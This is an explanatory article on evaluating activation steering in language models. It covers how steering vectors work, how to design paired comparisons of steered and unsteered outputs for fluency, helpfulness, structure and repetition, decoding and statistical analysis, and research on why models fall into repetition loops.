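# Comparing Steered and Unsteered Language Model Outputs: Fluency, Helpfulness, Structure and Repetition

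## What steering does to a model and what a comparison measures

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering its activations, the numbers it computes internally while generating text. Researchers usually do this by adding a vector to the activations. The weights learned in training do not change. Steering can make a model more or less sycophantic, shift the tone of its summaries or make it bring up a chosen subject. It can also make the text clumsy, wrong, badly organised or repetitive, and researchers check for these problems by comparing the text with the same model's unsteered output.

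The best-known example is Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a steered version of Claude 3 Sonnet that the public could use for 24 hours in May 2024. Anthropic's researchers had found a pattern of activation that appeared whenever the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge or saw a picture of it, and they strengthened that pattern. When a user asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison described asking the model to name a pet pelican. Its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", which it called a good fit for a pelican with "its striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables". The reply was grammatical but gave the pelican features of the bridge.

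### How the intervention works

A language model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on all the text so far, including the user's prompt. The software running the model then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process, several hundred times for an answer of a few paragraphs.

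A model turns text into probabilities by passing it through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token position, modifies it and passes it to the next layer. These lists are called activations. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested models including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position, and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which has 28 layers and 3,584. A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and steering relies on the idea that directions in that space correspond to concepts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the research paper behind Golden Gate Claude, calls this the linear representation hypothesis.

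If a concept has a direction, one can push the model along it. At a chosen layer, steering replaces the activation h with

h + αv

where v is the steering vector, the direction meant to represent the concept or behaviour, and α is the steering strength. The layers above work on the altered numbers, and different probabilities come out at the top. A negative α pushes away from the concept, and α = 0 gives back the unsteered model. The addition normally happens again at every token of the answer. Each chosen token also becomes part of the text that the model reads next, so after a few sentences the steered model is continuing a passage that it might never have written unsteered. Small disturbances can build up this way, and strong steering often ends in degenerate repetition.

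The simplest way to get the vector is to average the activations over texts that show the behaviour and subtract the average over texts that do not, a method called difference of means. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), the method that Raj tests, does this with matched pairs of answers. Another source is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to break activations down into a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. It supplies a direction for each feature; the bridge was one entry in a dictionary of about 34 million. Researchers can also train the vector directly, adjusting its numbers until the model gives a high probability to example responses that contain the concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) do this in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark of steering methods, and call the result a supervised steering vector.

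The bridge experiment differs slightly from the formula above. *Scaling Monosemanticity* clamped the feature, holding it at ten times its highest observed value regardless of what the model was reading. The amount added therefore varies from token to token, whereas plain addition uses the same αv throughout. At that setting, the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

Steering strengths are not comparable across papers. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steer summaries with strengths from −5 to 5, which multiply the raw difference of means. Raj uses strengths from −2 to 2, but first rescales the vectors within each layer to a common length. Wu and colleagues multiply a "steering factor" by the largest activation recorded for the concept. A strength of 2 therefore means something different in each paper. Even within one paper, the same strength can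 have a small effect at one layer and a large effect at another, because activations differ in size from layer to layer. Raj addresses this by reporting the length of the added vector αv as a fraction of the average length of the unsteered activations at that layer. If the activations have an average length of 50 and v has length 10, a strength of 2 gives 20/50, or 0.4.

### Target effect, side effects and the "base model"

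The target effect is the change that the experimenter wants, such as mentioning the bridge. A side effect is any other change in the output, measured against the unsteered model. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, turn this into arithmetic. They run both versions on the same prompts, score every quality so that higher is better, and compute

side effect = unsteered score − steered score.

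If average fluency falls from 1.9 to 1.5, the side effect on fluency is 0.4. A negative result means that steering improved the quality being measured. Yang and colleagues found that some weak interventions raised scores unrelated to their target.

How common side effects appear depends a good deal on how many properties one measures. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) covers 67 behaviours in three models and concludes that steering rarely changes only the intended one. Braun and colleagues tracked four properties of summaries (topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability) and found little spillover among them, except that steering towards toxicity also made the summaries more negative. Steering sentiment barely changed toxicity. Their vectors also did considerable damage to the quality of the writing and its faithfulness to the source article, which measuring only the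 four properties would have missed.

Measuring the effect of steering requires a comparison with the right model, and the term "base model" can make it unclear which model that is. Many papers use it for the model at zero steering strength. It can also mean a model that has only gone through pretraining, the first stage of learning from large amounts of text, and has never learned to follow instructions. Templeton and colleagues use this second meaning when they point out that they studied the finetuned Claude 3 Sonnet and not the base version. Yang and colleagues use the first meaning, since their "unsteered base model" is an instruction-tuned Gemma 2. Wu and colleagues use both. In their main text, they apply steering methods to "the base model", meaning instruction-tuned Gemma 2, but in a footnote they use "base LM" for the version without instruction training.

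An "unsteered model" is the same model run with the same prompt and settings but no intervention, while a "pretrained-only model" is one without instruction training. Someone who confuses the two may compare a steered assistant with a pretrained-only model and credit steering with differences that instruction training made. The error could be large, because a pretrained-only model continues text and may well follow a question with more questions, so even a badly damaged assistant could look helpful next to it.

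### Four qualities that can fail separately

Fluency is how grammatical and natural the text is, regardless of its content. Helpfulness is how well the response does what the user asked, which includes being correct. Structure is how the response is organised and formatted: the order of its parts, its paragraphs and lists, any format the user required, its length, and whether it ends properly. Repetition becomes a fault when words or phrases recur so often that the text stops conveying anything new, which is called degenerate repetition.

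Suppose a user asks how to soft-boil an egg. A good answer would list four steps: boil a pan of water, lower the egg in with a spoon, cook it for six minutes, then cool it under cold water and peel it. Each of the invented answers below damages one quality and leaves the other three mostly intact.

| What fails | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| Fluency | 1. Water in pan bring to boiling. 2. Egg with spoon lower inside. 3. For six minute cook. 4. Under water cold make cool, then peeling. |
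| Helpfulness | 1. Bring a pan of water to the boil. 2. Lower the egg in with a spoon. 3. Cook it for twenty minutes. 4. Cool it under cold water and peel it. |
| Structure | Peel the egg after cooling it under cold water. Before that it needs six minutes in the pan. You lower it in with a spoon, and the water should be boiling by then. |
| Repetition | 1. Bring a pan of water to the boil. 2. Lower the egg in with a spoon. 3. Cook it for six minutes. The yolk will be soft. The yolk will be soft. The yolk will be soft. The yolk will be soft. 4. Cool it under cold water and peel it. |

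The second answer differs from the sound one by a single number, so the user ends up with a hard-boiled egg. Measures of grammar, layout or repeated phrases would not detect this error. The qualities do sometimes overlap. If the user had asked for numbered steps, the third answer would fail on helpfulness as well, and a loop that ran for two pages instead of four sentences would lower the scores for all the other qualities.

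Real steered text degrades in a similar way. Braun and colleagues describe two stages of decline once the strength passes about 2 in either direction. The model first invents facts that suit the steering. When steered towards positive sentiment, for example, it adds happy events that are not in the source article. It starts repeating words associated with the vector only at higher strengths. Invented facts were far more common when steering sentiment than when steering readability, presumably because a cheerful summary needs cheerful content, whereas simple wording can go with any content. An experimenter who checked only for repetition would have missed them.

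The scores in common use cover the four qualities unevenly. Wu and colleagues rate each response from 0 to 2 on how well it incorporates the concept, how fluent it is, and how well it relates to the instruction. Yang and colleagues describe the top mark on this last scale as "clearly and directly related". The twenty-minute egg answer fits that description. Relevance is therefore a weaker standard than helpfulness, and a high score for it is not evidence that an answer is right. None of the three scores measures structure separately.

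### Why the comparison needs generated text

Much of the evidence that steering works comes from multiple-choice tests, in which the model never writes an answer. The experimenter gives it a question with two options, one showing the target behaviour and one not, and reads off the probabilities of the two answer tokens. Raj's main behaviour score is the share that goes to the first:

score = P(target option) / (P(target option) + P(other option))

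This fraction excludes every other token in the vocabulary. In a hypothetical example, an unsteered model gives a probability of 0.60 to the target option and 0.30 to the other, for a score of 0.67. Strong steering then moves 99% of the probability onto an irrelevant word, leaving 0.009 for the target option and 0.001 for the other. The score rises to 0.90. By this measure the model has become easier to steer, but if left to write freely, it would almost certainly produce the irrelevant word. This kind of test also measures only one position, so it cannot detect faults that develop over hundreds of tokens.

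Raj's multiple-choice tests did not detect a failure that later appeared in free writing. The steering strengths had passed a check on three multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge, science and common sense, with a permitted loss of three percentage points. Raj then had four models write free answers to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours, with negative steering, no steering and positive steering, which makes 288 sets of three answers. In 12 sets, at least one answer was still running after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, on seven of the 24 refusal prompts under negative steering and five of the 24 hallucination prompts under positive steering. The failure rate was above 20% in both conditions, which would matter to anyone using the model. Accuracy also fell, by about 10 points on average, on school mathematics problems, where the model has to write out its working. With only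 64 questions, though, the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 conditions.

Most recent studies grade outputs with an LLM judge, a language model instructed to score or compare them. Yang and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini, and Raj uses GPT-5.6 Sol. How much to trust these judgments depends on which quality is being assessed and on whether anyone has checked them against human ratings.

Even the target effect can look different when it is judged on free text instead of multiple-choice questions. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024) reports that CAA made a model choose the more corrigible option (the one more accepting of human correction) but failed to make it write corrigible answers. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) finds the same for refusal, which published CAA vectors increased greatly on A/B questions but not in generated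 text. Sycophancy showed the opposite pattern, with no gain on the questions and a clear gain in the text. In Raj's free answers, sycophancy rose with positive steering and fell with negative steering, while hallucination scores rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a four-point scale in both cases.

Multiple-choice tests may be a reasonable guide to which steering method to try. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) compares several ways of constructing the vector and finds that the difference of means does best on multiple-choice tests and also comes first on most datasets when GPT-4 rates free answers. But GPT-4 was rating how well each answer matched the target behaviour, and an answer can match it perfectly and still be ungrammatical, false or far too long.

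## Designing the paired comparison

In a paired comparison, several versions of one model respond to the same prompts, and the experimenter compares their scores on each prompt. Some prompts are harder than others for every version, and subtracting one version's score from another's on the same prompt removes much of that variation. The experimenter has to choose the versions (called arms), the prompts, the decoding settings that control how the software picks tokens, and the statistical analysis. A poor choice of any of these can produce a difference unrelated to steering or hide a real effect of steering.

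### The arms

The unsteered arm is needed to rule out faults the model already had. An instruction-tuned model may overuse bullet points or invent facts even without steering. Yang and colleagues therefore pair every steering strength with strength zero for the same concept.

With plain addition, the unsteered arm can run through the steering code with α set to 0. This also tests the code, because the output should match the unmodified model's when both runs always pick the most probable token. With clamping, the unsteered arm needs the clamp switched off, because holding a feature at zero is itself an intervention that removes the feature wherever it would have been active.

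A second batch of unsteered outputs is also worth having, because comparing it with the first is a null test, where the true difference is zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a test. If the second batch keeps scoring significantly lower than the first, something is wrong with the scoring or the analysis, and the same error could be mistaken for a side effect of steering.

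The steered arm should cover several strengths, since a vector that seems harmless at one strength can badly damage the output at another. Wu and colleagues try fourteen steering factors between 0.2 and 5. The suitable range depends on the method. Yang and colleagues use 0.04 to 1 for a method that rotates the activations and 1 to 200 for one that adjusts selected components of the model. Negative strengths are also useful. When Yang and colleagues reversed the weak interventions that had improved unrelated scores, the gains disappeared or turned into losses, which would not happen if any small disturbance could produce them.

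The prompted arm is the unsteered model with an added instruction asking for the target effect. It helps to separate the cost of the effect from the cost of the method. An answer about tax returns that keeps mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge is less relevant however the bridge got there. Yang and colleagues measured changes from the unsteered model on Gemma 2 2B, using English instructions and scales from 0 to 2:

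| Arm | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt written by a language model for each concept | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 |
| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 0.765 | 0.304 | 0.019 |
| Difference-of-means vector, strength 0.8 | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 |

Both prompts brought in far more of the concept than the vector did, with almost no loss of fluency. Mentioning the concept therefore does not make the text clumsy, and the vector's fluency loss of 0.260 must come from how the vector works. The relevance scores are less clear-cut, because the fixed prompt lost slightly more relevance than the vector but added more than twice as much of the concept. A fairer comparison would match the arms on target effect, for instance by finding the steering strength at which the steered concept score equals the prompted one.

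The wording of the prompt also affects the comparison. The fixed prompt instructs the model to include the concept even where it makes no sense, which encourages irrelevant answers. An experimenter should publish the exact wording and show the judge only the user's original instruction, so that the judge evaluates every arm's outputs against the same instruction.

The last arm uses a control vector with no particular meaning, because any disturbance as large as a steering vector might damage the text, whatever its direction. Yang and colleagues build their steering vectors from 72 pairs of responses per concept, where only one response in each pair expresses the concept. For their control, they randomly divide the same responses into two groups and subtract the averages as usual. The concept is then about equally common in both groups, so it mostly cancels out.

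The control has to be as long as the real vector, and it will not be without rescaling. If each response contributes one activation, the difference between the averages of two random groups of 72 has a typical length of

√(1/72 + 1/72) = 1/6

of the distance between a single response and the overall average. A vector that short may well do no harm, and the comparison would then wrongly suggest that the direction of the real vector was to blame for the damage. Stretching it solves this problem but also magnifies any trace of the concept left by an uneven shuffle. With 40 concept responses in one group and 32 in the other, the control contains (40 − 32)/72, or 11%, of the original vector even before stretching. Putting 36 in each group avoids this. Several shuffles are better than one, because a single shuffle may happen to point in an unusual direction.

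If a control vector of the same length lowers fluency as much as the real vector does, that length is enough to explain the damage. If the control leaves fluency intact, the damage depends on the real vector's direction.

### The prompts

The prompts should be open-ended instructions, and the target concept should fit only some of them. Someone steering towards the Golden Gate Bridge might ask what to see in San Francisco and how to unblock a sink. The unsteered model will probably mention the bridge when answering the first question, so the concept score has little room to rise, but a steered answer can mention the bridge and still be helpful. In an answer about the sink, almost any mention of the bridge is an effect of steering and makes the answer worse. It is better to report results for the two kinds of prompt separately, because an average over both depends on how many of each the experimenter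 included.

Wu and colleagues give an example of a steering concept that does not fit the prompt. They asked Gemma 2 9B to explain natural selection while using a sparse-autoencoder feature to steer it towards "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". The output called natural selection a resounding success and described it as an event with enthusiastic participants. The judge scored it 2 for fluency, 1 for the concept and 1 for relevance.

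The same strength can also have very different effects on different prompts, so testing only one prompt can give a misleading idea of the right strength. In an attempt to recreate Golden Gate Claude with the Eiffel Tower and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model was asked who it was. It described itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at 11. When it was asked for business ideas, steering had no obvious effect at 8, and the model clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

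Tuning and testing must use separate prompts. Choosing the steering strength with the highest score favours one whose score was raised by chance, and testing it on the same prompts counts that chance gain as quality. For example, if fourteen strengths all deserve an average score of 0.50, and each measured average has an independent error of about 0.10, the highest measured average will be about 0.67. The errors are smaller when each average covers many outputs, and they partly cancel when every strength is scored on the same prompts, but the bias is always upward.

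Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they may have this problem, because they choose strengths on their full set of English test prompts. It is probably minor in their case, since they choose only one strength per method, using an average over as many as 5,000 responses. Choosing a strength for each concept separately on a handful of prompts would be much riskier. The texts used to build the vector should be a third set, separate from the prompts used to choose the strength and the test prompts.

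### AxBench as the common template

Many of these choices follow AxBench, whose protocol later studies have copied in whole or in part. AxBench covers 500 concepts from a public list of sparse-autoencoder features. For each concept, Wu and colleagues draw ten instructions at random from AlpacaEval, a public collection of about 800 requests like those people make to chatbots. The steered model answers each instruction at all fourteen steering strengths, writing up to 128 tokens each time. This produces 70,000 responses for one method at one layer.

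GPT-4o-mini then gives every response a 0, 1 or 2 for concept, relevance and fluency, using a separate prompt for each. It writes a short explanation before each score, which worked much better than giving the number alone. Wu and colleagues also tried a single prompt for both the instruction and the concept, but the judge tended to overlook a missing concept as long as the response followed the instruction. They added the fluency score because a model could otherwise do well by producing disconnected words related to the concept and the question.

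For each concept, the first five of the ten instructions are used to choose the strength with the highest harmonic mean of the three scores, and the other five are used to test that strength. Prompting has no strength to tune, so it gets one response per test instruction.

This is a good template for ranking steering methods, but it needs additions before it can measure side effects. The table of steering results has no unsteered arm and no random vector, so it shows which methods score higher but not how much each method reduced fluency. Yang and colleagues add both while keeping the instructions, the scales and nearly all of the judge's wording.

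The 128-token limit, which Yang and colleagues also keep for these three scores, is a more serious weakness. It allows about a hundred words, and several sample responses in AxBench stop mid-sentence. The judge's prompts refer to the response as a "sentence fragment" and include an instruction to disregard completeness when scoring fluency. A comparison under these rules cannot show whether steering makes answers longer, prevents them from ending, or makes them loop after the first paragraph.

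### Decoding settings

Every arm should use the same temperature, length limit and chat template. Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is. The software divides each token's raw score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. A temperature of 1.0 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, while 0.5 squares them and rescales them to sum to 1, so a token that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. Outputs from a steered model at 0.5 and an unsteered one at 1.0 would therefore differ even if the steering vector had no effect.

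Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the noise from random sampling. In one example, a model takes a true/false test on which its chance of giving the right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature 1, the total variance for single answers is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from the random choice of answers. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so its answer to each question is either certainly right or certainly wrong. The variance between questions rises to 1/4, which leaves the total unchanged.

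Temperature 1 also has an advantage in this example, because repeating each question and averaging the answers brings the total down towards 1/12, whereas repeats at temperature 0 give the same answer. Changing the temperature can shift the average score too. If the chances run from 1/3 to 1 instead, the average is 2/3 at temperature 1 and 3/4 at temperature 0. Temperature 0 is still reasonable for some purposes. Yang and colleagues use it when they test how much a vector depends on its training examples, because sampling noise would obscure the differences between vectors.

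The length limit should be well above the length of normal unsteered answers, and the experimenter should record whether each output ended on its own or reached the limit. Raj's runaway answers were still going after 4,096 tokens, but with a limit of 128 tokens they would have looked like ordinary truncated text.

The chat template is the set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply. Instruction-tuned models learn to answer within their own template and may behave strangely without it. Results can also differ on pretrained-only models. Yang and colleagues put every input into the model's native template. The steered and unsteered runs should use the same template and any system prompt should be the same in both. Researchers should also report whether they apply the vector to the prompt tokens or only to the answer tokens.

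Steered and unsteered outputs can diverge even when both arms use the same random seed. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers that the software uses to pick tokens. Suppose the next random number is 0.55, and the unsteered model gives "the" a probability of 0.50 and "a" a probability of 0.30. The software adds the probabilities in order until the total exceeds 0.55, so it picks "a". If steering raises the probability of "the" to 0.60, the software picks "the" instead. From then on the two arms continue different texts, and the shared random numbers no longer help align their outputs.

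Even a weak steering vector will make the two outputs diverge fairly quickly. If the chance of a first difference is 2% at each token, only 13% of pairs are still identical after 100 tokens. Comparing the fiftieth word of one answer with the fiftieth word of the other is therefore meaningless, so each pair consists of two whole answers to the same prompt. A change of wording is also not evidence that steering did anything important. Recording the seed still helps others reproduce the outputs.

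Sampling several answers per prompt makes each pair more reliable. Averaging the scores of K answers divides the variance from sampling by K but doesn't change the variance between prompts. In Miller's example of evenly spread difficulty, two answers per question reduce the variance of the average score by a third and four reduce it by half, but the reduction can never exceed two thirds. Each prompt's averaged score counts as one observation. Treating 400 prompts with four answers each as 1,600 independent results would make the error bars too small.

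When each answer costs the same and there are plenty of prompts, new prompts are a better use of the budget than repeated answers. With B answers in total, the variance of the average is

(K × variance between prompts + sampling variance) / B

which is lowest at K = 1. Repeats are still the only way to find out how often steering fails on a given prompt. If a vector causes a loop in one answer out of five, a single sample has an 80% chance of missing it, and five samples have a 33% chance. Four or five answers per prompt seems a sensible compromise if the experimenter suspects collapse.

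### The dispute over repetition penalties

Many steering studies add a repetition penalty, which lowers the raw score of any token that has already appeared, including full stops, list markers and the name of the target concept. A common version divides positive scores by the penalty and multiplies negative scores by it. A penalty of 1.1 reduces a score of 10 to about 9.1, which makes the token roughly 2.5 times less likely relative to tokens without a penalty.

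Wu and colleagues use a temperature of 1.0 and no penalty. They argue that people normally use language models this way and that applying a penalty is not the fairest setting for a comparison. They also find that decoding choices can raise or lower a method's steering score, and that perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, rises more sharply with penalties.

The Eiffel Tower experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct supports the other side. The main problem with the steered outputs was repetition, which a repetition penalty of 1.1 and a temperature of 0.5 reduced. Fluency and relevance improved, and the model mentioned the tower at least as often as before. Both settings changed together, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the penalty. It also covered only one concept and one model.

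Default settings show what the steering vector does to the model, including any tendency to loop. Adding a repetition penalty shows how good the steered model can be once the settings are adjusted to suit it, which is what a developer building a product would want to know. But the penalty can also hide damage. It pushes a model that is about to repeat itself to write something else, which keeps the count of repeated phrases low.

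A study should report results both under default settings and with the penalty applied to every arm. Suppose the average fluency under default settings is 1.9 unsteered and 1.2 steered, and with the penalty it is 1.8 and 1.5. Steering lowers fluency by 0.7 points under default settings and by 0.3 with the penalty. Someone who used the penalty only on the steered arm would compare 1.5 with 1.9 and report a drop of 0.4, which is not the effect of steering under either setting.

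### Analysing the differences

The analysis starts by subtracting the steered score from the unsteered score on each prompt. The average of these differences is the estimated side effect. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n, where n is the number of prompts, and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. Miller recommends this paired analysis wherever two models answer the same questions. It works because

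variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

and the covariance is positive when both arms find the same prompts hard. If both arms have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (A worked example in Miller gives a reduction of one third for this correlation, but the formula above, which is also Miller's, gives a half.)

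With 400 prompts per arm and no pairing, a difference has to reach 1.96 × √(2/400) = 0.14 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level. If the scores are paired and have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.10. For fluency scores with a standard deviation of 0.6, the paired threshold is a loss of 0.06 points on the scale from 0 to 2.

An experiment can reliably find only effects larger than these thresholds. A true difference of exactly 0.10 would fall short of significance about half the time, because the measured difference is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. Miller's formula replaces 1.96 with 2.80 to give the smallest true difference that an experiment would detect 80% of the time. The table gives the results in standard deviations, with a correlation of 0.5 for the paired columns.

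| Prompts per arm | Significance threshold, unpaired | Significance threshold, paired | Detected 80% of the time, unpaired | Detected 80% of the time, paired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| 400 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The first row may help explain why an average drop of 10 points on Raj's 64 mathematics questions was statistically clear in so few conditions. For a model that gets three quarters of the answers right, the standard deviation is about 43 percentage points, so the paired threshold is just under 11 points.

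A correlation of 0.5 may be optimistic. Random sampling weakens the correlation because the randomness in one arm's answer is independent of the randomness in the other's. Under Miller's assumptions about difficulty, a correlation of 0.5 between the underlying averages drops to 0.17 with one answer per prompt and 0.33 with four. Scores near the top of the scale can also weaken it. If the unsteered model gets 2 for fluency on nearly every prompt, its scores vary too little to correlate much with the steered scores. Pairing does no harm in that case, but it adds little precision. A pilot run on the tuning prompts can provide the actual correlation.

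### Concepts, prompts and many metrics

The calculations so far treat each prompt as independent evidence, which is reasonable for a study that draws conclusions about only one vector. A study of steering in general has to use many concepts, and all the outputs for one concept share a vector. If that vector is bad, all those outputs are likely to be bad.

The standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of prompts per concept and r is the correlation between differences within a concept. With 20 concepts, 20 prompts per concept and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 6.7 times as large as it would be for 400 independent prompts, so the 400 outputs carry about as much information as 60 independent ones. The paired threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.25 standard deviations. Using more concepts with fewer prompts each would be more informative, and one strength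 of AxBench is that it tests 500 concepts on five prompts each.

Corrections this large occur with real data. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing's finding that typical language model evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

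One remedy is to resample whole concepts. Yang and colleagues draw concepts at random with replacement, keep each concept's results at all strengths together, and recalculate the averages. They do this 5,000 times and take the middle 95% of those averages as the confidence interval. This keeps the comparison paired and accounts for the grouping by concept. They note that the interval does not cover variation from retraining the vectors, or the additional variation from generating and judging new answers.

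Prompts can form groups as well. Drawing ten instructions for each of 500 concepts from a pool of about 800 uses each instruction about six times, so a difficult one will affect several concepts. A mixed model can handle both kinds of grouping and more than two arms. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) describes such a model, in which each score depends on a fixed effect for the language model under test and random effects for the questions or groups of questions. With two language models, it gives the same results as Miller's paired and clustered formulas.

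For steering, the arms replace the models, and prompts and concepts are the random effects. The analysis has to let the concept effect differ between arms. Otherwise it accounts for some concepts scoring lower overall, but not for some vectors doing more damage than others, which is the variation that matters most here.

The experimenter also has to correct for the number of tests. Yang and colleagues use eleven measures of side effects. If steering had no effect and the measures were independent, eleven tests at the 5% level would have a 43% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Repeating them at fourteen steering strengths makes 154 tests, which would produce nearly eight false alarms on average.

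Holm's method is a simple correction for multiple tests. If, for example, fluency, helpfulness, structure and repetition give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20, the smallest must be below 0.05/4, the next below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the last below 0.05. The procedure stops at the first failure. Fluency and helpfulness pass, but structure fails because 0.03 is above 0.025, although it would be significant if tested alone. Choosing the main measures and one or two main steering strengths before looking at the test results keeps the number of tests down.

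A small experiment can easily miss real damage, so a non-significant result does not show that steering is harmless. To support a claim of no meaningful side effect, the experimenter needs an equivalence test with a limit fixed in advance. Suppose a change in fluency of less than 0.1 points would not matter to users, and the measured loss is 0.04. With 400 independent prompts and a standard deviation of 0.6 for the differences, the 90% confidence interval for the loss runs from −0.01 to 0.09. The whole interval lies within 0.1 of zero, so the claim is justified at the 5% level. With 64 prompts and the same average loss and standard deviation, the interval runs from −0.08 to 0.16, and the experiment cannot rule out a loss that would matter to users.

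## Why strong steering makes a model repeat itself

Language models repeated themselves long before researchers began steering them. Steering seems to strengthen this tendency, so most of the evidence on what causes repetition comes from unsteered models.

### Loops in unsteered models

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, write 5,000 continuations of web pages, each up to 200 tokens long. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, produced repetitive text in 74% of cases, compared with 0.28% for human text. Sampling at random from the model's full probability distribution reduced the rate to 0.22%, but it sometimes picked very unlikely tokens, and the text drifted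 into nonsense. The paper proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. With a total of 95%, 0.36% of continuations were repetitive.

The model therefore gives looping text a very high probability, which rises as the loop continues. Holtzman and colleagues repeated a phrase many times and found that its probability rose with each repetition. This happened with the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones.

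*Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) attributes repetition to the way models are trained. Standard training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the actual next word in human text. It puts little weight on which word ranks first, and it never has the model continue its own writing. In their experiments, repeated word sequences made up 43% of greedy continuations, compared with 0.5% of human ones. The model also favoured repetition when predicting the next word of human text. Its top prediction appeared among the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, while the actual next word did so 49% of the time.

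Their remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty of −log(1 − p) for each unwanted token, where p is the probability that the model gives it. The penalty is 2.3 for a repeated word with a probability of 0.9, but only 0.1 for one with a probability of 0.1. Fewer than 1,500 such training updates on the model's own continuations reduced repetition substantially. That makes the training objective a plausible cause of repetition, although the penalty could work without removing the original cause.

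Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the feedback more closely. They repeated a sentence up to 100 times, gave the text to a model with 750 million parameters, and recorded the probability of each token in each copy. In the sequence "I love oranges. I love", for example, they would compare the probability of "oranges" with its probability after the first "I love". A single earlier copy of the sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. The probabilities kept rising with further copies until they levelled off. They rose faster and levelled off higher for sentences that had a higher probability at the start, which helps to explain why greedy decoding does so badly, since it produces likely sentences.

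The effect also occurs in larger models. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, repeated the sentence "Answer is A" in the input to LLaMA 7B, and the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. All the models they tested, from 125 million to 65 billion parameters, showed strong reinforcement of whole sentences, even ones made of random tokens. Repetition also reinforced pairs of tokens. When they kept two neighbouring tokens and replaced everything around them with random tokens each time, the probability of the second token after the first still rose from about 0 to 0.4 after several repetitions. When other tokens separated the two, it reached about 0.2. The reinforcement was stronger in larger models.

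Current models loop much less often in normal use, but they still do it sometimes. *LZ Penalty* (2025) documents Gemini 2.5 Pro getting stuck in a loop while working in the code editor Cursor.

### Training data, copying circuits and neurons

Some repetition is useful. An article about a person repeats that person's name, so a model that predicts the name again will score well in training. Yan and colleagues counted words in 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and found that the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again. They infer that models learn this pattern and extend it to longer phrases.

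In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) attribute even more of the repetition to the training data. They found that repetition in the training data correlates strongly with repetition in the output. When they kept the model from attending to some of the repeated words during training, it repeated itself much less. They argue that earlier remedies, including those aimed at the training objective, work because they too penalise repetition in the training data.

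Other researchers look for the cause inside the trained network. They mainly suspect induction heads, parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. If "Golden" came before "Gate" once, an induction head will make "Gate" more likely the next time "Golden" appears. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) notes that the two accounts overlap, because repetition in the training data affects whether induction heads form and how well they work, and describes the dispute as unsettled. The experiments that establish a causal role for the data used models trained for that purpose, so they cover few models and a single training recipe.

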